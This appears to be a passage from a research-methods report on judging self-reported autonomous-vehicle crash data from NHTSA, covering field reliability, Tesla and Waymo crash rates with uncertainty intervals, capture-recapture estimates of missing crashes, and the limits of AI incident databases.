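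The public might not have learned of the dragging any sooner, because NHTSA releases crash data monthly and Forbes reported the dragging within four days. The woman's access to the analyses would not have made them public either, since she settled. Neither design would have stopped Cruise's communications staff from telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop, because both govern only what a company tells the government.

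## What researchers can and cannot infer from the public data

Until one of these proposals becomes law, researchers have to work with crash reports that companies write themselves and sometimes partly withhold. Parts of those reports are still reliable enough to use without other evidence.

### How far to trust each field

A field in NHTSA's crash data deserves more trust if a company gains little in court by slanting it and if someone outside the company can check it. The table grades the main fields on both criteria. An A means a researcher can normally rely on the entry alone, a B means it has known gaps, a C means it needs a second source, and a D means it gives only the company's account.

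| Field | Room for legal incentives | Can an outsider check it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe robotaxi crash happened | Little, because police and bystanders usually know too | Usually | A |
| A severe Level 2 crash happened | Some, because a company can avoid looking for crashes | The crash, but seldom the role of the system | C |
| Month and city | Very little | Usually | A |
| Injury | Some, because a company need not follow up | Sometimes, through police or court records | B |
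| System engaged | Considerable for Level 2, less for robotaxis | Rarely, without the vehicle's logs | C |
| Narrative | Great, because it is free text that lawyers may edit | Only in part | D |
| Implied fault | Great, because readers infer it mostly from the narrative | Only with logs, video or testimony | D |

A low grade means that a company could shade the field and might get away with it. It isn't evidence that any company has.

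Dates and places seldom help anyone in court, and the main risk in using them is counting one crash twice. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, but warns that it can be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. Researchers should therefore also compare the city, month, time and vehicle in the reports.

Injury entries are weaker because companies often file before they know who was hurt. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the injury field is "unknown" for a 53 mph crash in Florida involving a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Coding "unknown" as "none" will make the cars look safer than the evidence supports.

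The field that records which system was engaged has contained plain errors. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, and in 2025 NHTSA was still working with them on corrections. The agency's charts used to sort crashes by whether a car was equipped with an ADS, but now sort them by which system was engaged. Searching by vehicle model doesn't solve the problem, since four of the eight Cybercab crashes that Loynds describes involved driverless cars and the other four involved cars with a human supervisor.

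A coded entry can mislead even when it is correct. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the company marked its system "verified engaged" in five robotaxi crashes in which its own narratives show a remote operator was driving. "Engaged" may be accurate if the software had been driving within the order's 30-second window before the crash. But two of the five reports didn't mark a remote operator in the field for the driver, so a researcher who used only the coded fields would probably blame the software for those crashes.

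Narratives can correct the coded fields, but they can also be unreliable. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes one in which an operator trying to "recover" a car from a dead-end road "made contact with a hidden tree stump". The word "hidden" excuses the operator and may well be accurate, but only the camera footage could confirm it. In a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, while the coded field gives the Tesla's movement as "Backing". The SUV's driver looks entirely at fault if the Tesla had stopped, but Tesla may share the blame if its car was reversing.

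That contradiction could be a clerical error. A researcher could look for others by comparing every published narrative with the coded fields in the same report. This would identify reports that need outside evidence, and it could show whether the narrative is usually the version that favors the company, but it wouldn't show which version is right.

### Why a count is not a rate

The crash database contains only crashes, so an operator who steers a stuck Tesla to safety produces no report. This is why every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, a pattern that Electrek points out and Loynds repeats. Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate how often interventions end in a collision without knowing how often operators step in, which Tesla doesn't disclose.

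Record-high crash counts have the same weakness. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's Level 2 cars had 236 reported crashes in July 2026, the most in any month up to then. But 苏 (2026) reported for Tencent News, in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, that Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the end of September, 67 percent more than a year earlier. More driving with the system on would produce more crashes even if the risk per mile stayed the same.

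A rate needs exposure, usually miles. Tesla's Austin robotaxis make a good exercise because the count is small and the mileage is uncertain. The company had reported 14 crashes in about eight months of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Dividing them by an estimated 800,000 miles gives

14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 crashes per million miles.

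Luck affects a count as small as 14 crashes. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a constant average rate. The 95 percent interval starts at 7.7, the lowest average that would produce 14 or more crashes at least 2.5 percent of the time. It ends at 23.5, the highest average that would produce 14 or fewer crashes that often. Dividing both by 0.8 million miles gives 9.6 to 29.4 crashes per million miles, so the highest plausible rate is about three times the lowest.

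The interval accounts only for chance and treats the mileage as exact, although the mileage is uncertain. In January, Electrek read a chart in Tesla's earnings report as showing about 500,000 miles through November 2025. By February it was reading Tesla's mileage data for the same period as roughly 700,000, in a passage quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), and it extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* notes that Tesla never confirmed the 800,000 figure. Adding the same 100,000 miles to the lower reading would give 600,000.

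Dividing Tesla's reported crashes by 700,000 miles would overstate its crash rate if the cars also drove unpaid miles. Electrek described the 700,000 as paid miles, but Tesla must report crashes whether or not anyone is paying, and two of its July 2025 crash narratives state that the car carried no passengers. If, hypothetically, the cars drove half a mile empty for every paid mile, the total would be 1.05 million miles.

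The human baseline is just as slippery. EVXL sets three versions side by side:

- one crash per 500,000 miles, counting only those that police record;
- one minor collision per 229,000 miles, Tesla's figure for its own drivers;
- one crash per 200,000 miles, including an estimate of those that nobody reports.

Together, the first and last figures imply that police record only about two in five crashes. The table shows how many times higher the robotaxis' rate would be than each baseline.

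| Miles assumed | Crashes per million miles, with 95 percent interval | Against 500,000 | Against 229,000 | Against 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 23.3 (12.8 to 39.2) | 11.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,200,000 | 11.7 (6.4 to 19.6) | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Every ratio is well above one, and the lowest rate in any of the intervals, 6.4 per million, exceeds the highest human baseline, 5 per million. But the robotaxi and human figures count different things, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. The 14 robotaxi crashes include a pedicab clipping a mirror and a collision with a dog that ran off afterward. Few people would report such events about their own cars, even in a survey.

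The 500,000-mile figure also appears to count each crash once, although many crashes involve two vehicles. American police record roughly six million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles, or about one per 530,000 miles. If the average crash involves 1.75 vehicles, an illustrative figure, the average vehicle is in 3.5 police-recorded crashes per million miles instead of 2, and the robotaxis' rate would be five times the baseline instead of almost nine.

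In six of the 14 crashes, the software drove into something stationary, a rate of 7.5 per million miles with an interval of 2.8 to 16.3. These are the crashes that look like the software's fault, but comparing only these six with the human baselines would understate Tesla's relative crash rate, because the baselines include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The figures justify concern about how often the cars hit stationary objects, but they don't establish that the cars were four or nine times as dangerous as a human driver. Every car in this early sample also carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented other crashes.

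### What the later Tesla figures show

By July 2026, paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, including 380,000 without a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla's AI chief said the unsupervised miles had "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in each of May, June and July, so the claim holds only if "notable" excludes most or all of them.

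Even a true record of zero crashes in 380,000 miles couldn't show that a car is safer than a human driver, because the distance is too short. If no crashes occur in *n* miles, the crash rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 380,000 miles, that is 7.9 crashes per million miles, well above any of the human crash baselines.

By the end of September, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 reported crashes, or about 12 per million miles (95 percent interval, 7.7 to 17.9). That is lower than the early Austin rate, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. One of the crashes sent someone to a hospital. The 95 percent interval for the rate of such crashes is about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, too wide to be useful.

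The crash and mileage figures don't support the idea that the driverless robotaxis were getting worse. Motorhead contends that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles and notes that driverless crashes jumped to nine in August. But the driverless cars had nine crashes over roughly 400,000 miles through July, or about 22 per million miles, and 15 more over about 1.6 million miles in August and September, or about 9 per million. Both rates are uncertain, and the July and September mileage figures may not count exactly the same kind of driving.

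### How many crashes are missing

A researcher can sometimes estimate how many crashes a list omits by comparing it with a second list. The first step is record linkage, which means deciding which entries on the two lists describe the same event. The researcher sorts pairs of entries into certain matches, doubtful matches and non-matches. Electrek linked records by hand when it matched Tesla's redacted reports to deaths reported in the local press. Waymo publishes its own crash file with NHTSA's report identifiers, which makes linkage much easier (Waymo, 2025).

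The second step is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If the first list contains *n*₁ crashes, the second *n*₂, and *m* crashes appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Suppose robotaxis have had 100 crashes in a city, but outsiders don't know the total. The company reports 50 of them based on its sensor data. Local news covers 40, including 20 that the company reported. So the company reported half of the crashes in the news. If it also reported half of all crashes, the total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100, which is correct.

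The formula assumes that both lists cover the same area, period and kind of crash, that the researcher has matched them correctly, and that being on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to be on the other. The last assumption is often false for crash reports because NHTSA counts a news story or a legal claim as notice, so either can trigger a report of a crash that the company would otherwise have missed.

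Suppose news stories prompt the company to report ten more crashes. Its list grows to 60, and the overlap grows to 30.

| | In the news | Not in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported it | 30 | 30 |
| Company did not report it | 10 | Unknown (in truth, 30) |

The estimate is now 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80, down from 100, even though the company has reported more crashes. The company has reported three quarters of the crashes in the news, and the formula wrongly assumes that it also reported three quarters of the rest. Lawsuits have the same effect if the second list comes from court files. Severity can also bias the estimate downward, even when a crash's appearance on one list doesn't cause it to be added to the other, because severe crashes are more likely to appear on both.

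Missed matches raise the estimate. If the researcher misses five of the 30 matches, perhaps because the company withheld the narratives, the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 25 = 96, which is close to the true number only because two errors happen to cancel out.

It is better to give a range. The two lists together document 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 different crashes, so the total can't be lower than that. To go higher, the researcher has to assume how strongly the lists depend on each other. Let *θ* be the odds that the company reports a crash in the news, divided by the odds that it reports one that isn't. If *b* crashes appear only on the company's list and *c* only in the news, the number missing from both is

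*θ* × *b* × *c* ÷ *m*.

Here that is 10 × *θ*. Independent lists have a *θ* of 1, which gives a total of 80. A *θ* of 3 gives the true total of 100, and a *θ* of 5 gives 120. If the researcher also treats the five doubtful pairs as separate crashes, the total for a *θ* of 5 rises to 180. A researcher who thinks that *θ* lies between 1 and 5 should report a range of 80 to 180, with 70 as the documented minimum. A point estimate of 80 would hide how much the total depends on guesswork.

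The method suits robotaxis better than Level 2 cars. A police officer can usually tell that a car is a robotaxi, but may not know whether a Tesla's driver had FSD on. A list of fatal Tesla crashes from the news would mix crashes with and without driver assistance, and Tesla holds most of the data needed to separate them. Electrek's matches don't provide an independent second list, because Electrek started from Tesla's reports and looked for the same deaths in the news.

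### Who gains from the other sources

Police usually have no stake in a robotaxi company's lawsuits, so their reports are a valuable check on where a crash happened and who was hurt. The reports are less reliable about the cause, because a driver who hits a robotaxi has reason to blame it and the company may be the only one with video. Police also miss many minor crashes.

Insurance claims capture some crashes that police don't, because people file them to get compensation. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a 25-million-mile comparison by Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims. A confidential settlement doesn't remove a claim from the insurer's count, so claims are especially useful where litigation hides the facts.

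Both companies benefit from a favorable result, though an insurer also loses money if it underestimates a risk. Claims also don't count every crash. If a human driver rear-ends a robotaxi, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer and doesn't count against Waymo. Injured people may take months or years to file a claim, so recent miles can look safer than they were.

Waymo publishes the most useful company data. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an air bag deployment and 82 percent fewer with any reported injury. A September update, Waymo (2026), covers 270 million miles and reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent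 fewer involving motorcyclists. By then, Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes had reached 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo benefits from these figures, but it has made them hard to distort. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so readers don't have to trust an account of who was to blame. Air bag deployments and serious injuries are also much harder to exclude by definition than minor damage. Waymo publishes its miles by location, so outsiders can recalculate the rates.

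The percentage reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because the counts are small. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* reports that an early 2026 update, covering 170 million miles, showed 90 percent fewer serious crashes than expected, or 27 fewer. This implies about 30 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the expected number is treated as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 71 to 98 percent. That is still a large improvement on human drivers, but the later rise to 94 and 95 percent could be due to chance.

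Deaths are too rare to support many conclusions, even over the distances Waymo has driven. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in crashes per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would produce about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would barely rule out the average rate.

Waymo also chooses the human benchmark. According to its safety hub, it compares its cars with drivers on surface streets, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to freeways. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. Peer review can catch a poor benchmark or a statistical mistake, but reviewers don't normally inspect a company's raw logs.

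### Tesla's statistics and Senator Markey's letter

Tesla's safety claims for its Level 2 cars are harder to check. In *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) writes that Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with driver assistance on in the third quarter of 2025. Its robotaxis in Austin had about one per 57,000 miles. The robotaxi crash rate is more than 100 times the driver-assistance rate, but Tesla's driver-assistance statistics count mainly severe crashes, while the robotaxi reports include scraped mirrors.

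In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine claims that FSD was seven or ten times safer than human driving. Their letter, published by Markey's office (2026), draws largely on a Reuters investigation and identifies four problems.

Tesla compared its own crashes in which an air bag deployed with national tow-away crashes, many of which were milder. It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It counted a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. It also relied on data that cars transmit automatically, so its count may miss crashes that destroy the transmitter.

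Suppose FSD drifts toward a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits the barrier eight seconds later. If the air bag deploys, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but would leave it out of its own FSD statistics. That choice could be fair when the driver caused the crash after taking over, but it also removes crashes in which FSD left the driver too little time to recover.

All four choices make FSD look safer, but the senators don't calculate by how much, and FSD might still have an advantage after they are corrected. The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the wrong baseline on purpose, since a better one was available, but that is weak evidence of intent. Tesla's most likely motive is also to sell cars, which conflicts with legal caution. A company can withhold the details of individual crashes and still advertise an average, because the average helps sell cars and gives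 a plaintiff little information about any one crash.

A shift toward city driving could also worsen the combined rate for all roads even if the software didn't get worse, because cities have more intersections and pedestrians. City driving rose from 36 percent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report, according to Motorhead. Comparing city miles only with other city miles would avoid this problem.

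The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted companies to report traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. Only weeks earlier, NHTSA had declined to collect mileage, so outsiders still depend on whatever each company chooses to publish.

### Databases of AI incidents

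There is usually no equivalent of NHTSA's data for AI systems other than vehicles. Public incident databases rely largely on news stories and court filings, so lawsuits affect which harms enter them. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the family sues, the complaint may quote the conversation and reporters may cover it. But if the company settles before anyone files, the databases may have no source from which to record the incident.

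A database entry can also look like independent confirmation when it draws on the same source as the reports it seems to confirm. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025) lists an Electrek article among its sources and labels its own explanation "AI generated". Electrek relies on NHTSA's data, which come from Tesla. A researcher who cites the federal report, the article and the database entry is therefore citing the same original account three times. These databases are useful for finding examples and seeing what kinds of harm occur, but they can't show how often AI systems fail, or whether one developer's systems fail more often than another's.

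### Rules for use

A researcher can use NHTSA's data alone to show that a company reported a severe crash in a given city and month. The data also support minimum counts, such as "Tesla reported at least 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026". A trend within one company is reasonable evidence if the reporting rules stayed the same, the mileage is known and the figures include uncertainty intervals.

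Researchers need a second source for claims about cause or fault, and for claims that nobody was hurt, that driver assistance was on in a Level 2 crash, or that a company had no crashes in some period. That source must be someone with separate access to the event, such as a police officer, a witness or an expert who has examined the logs. A news story that quotes the company's report doesn't qualify. If the San Francisco cyclist's crash appears in the federal data, a researcher can cite it as a collision that sent a cyclist to a hospital, but needs the logs or sworn testimony before blaming the software.

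The public data don't support some comparisons. Counts of Level 2 crashes can't rank manufacturers, because a company whose cars transmit more data will learn of more crashes. Totals from before and after June 2025 shouldn't be compared, because they reflect different rules. Robotaxi reports include scrapes, so they shouldn't be compared with a human baseline that counts only crashes serious enough to involve the police. Crash rates from different cities are also a poor basis for ranking companies. According to Archer (2026), robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities, so a company could look safer because it drives more there.

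Comparing two companies in one city is better but still difficult. By early 2026, Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in Austin, according to EVXL, and it had driven 6.34 million miles there through September 2025, according to Gioino. That is 7.9 incidents per million miles, less than half of Tesla's 17.5. Waymo's true rate was probably lower, because the incident count covers several more months than the mileage. But Tesla's cars had safety monitors, its mileage was an estimate, and the two fleets may have driven on different streets at different hours. A fair ranking would need both companies' total miles by month and road type, and would count only outcomes that neither company can easily exclude by definition, such as air bag deployments.
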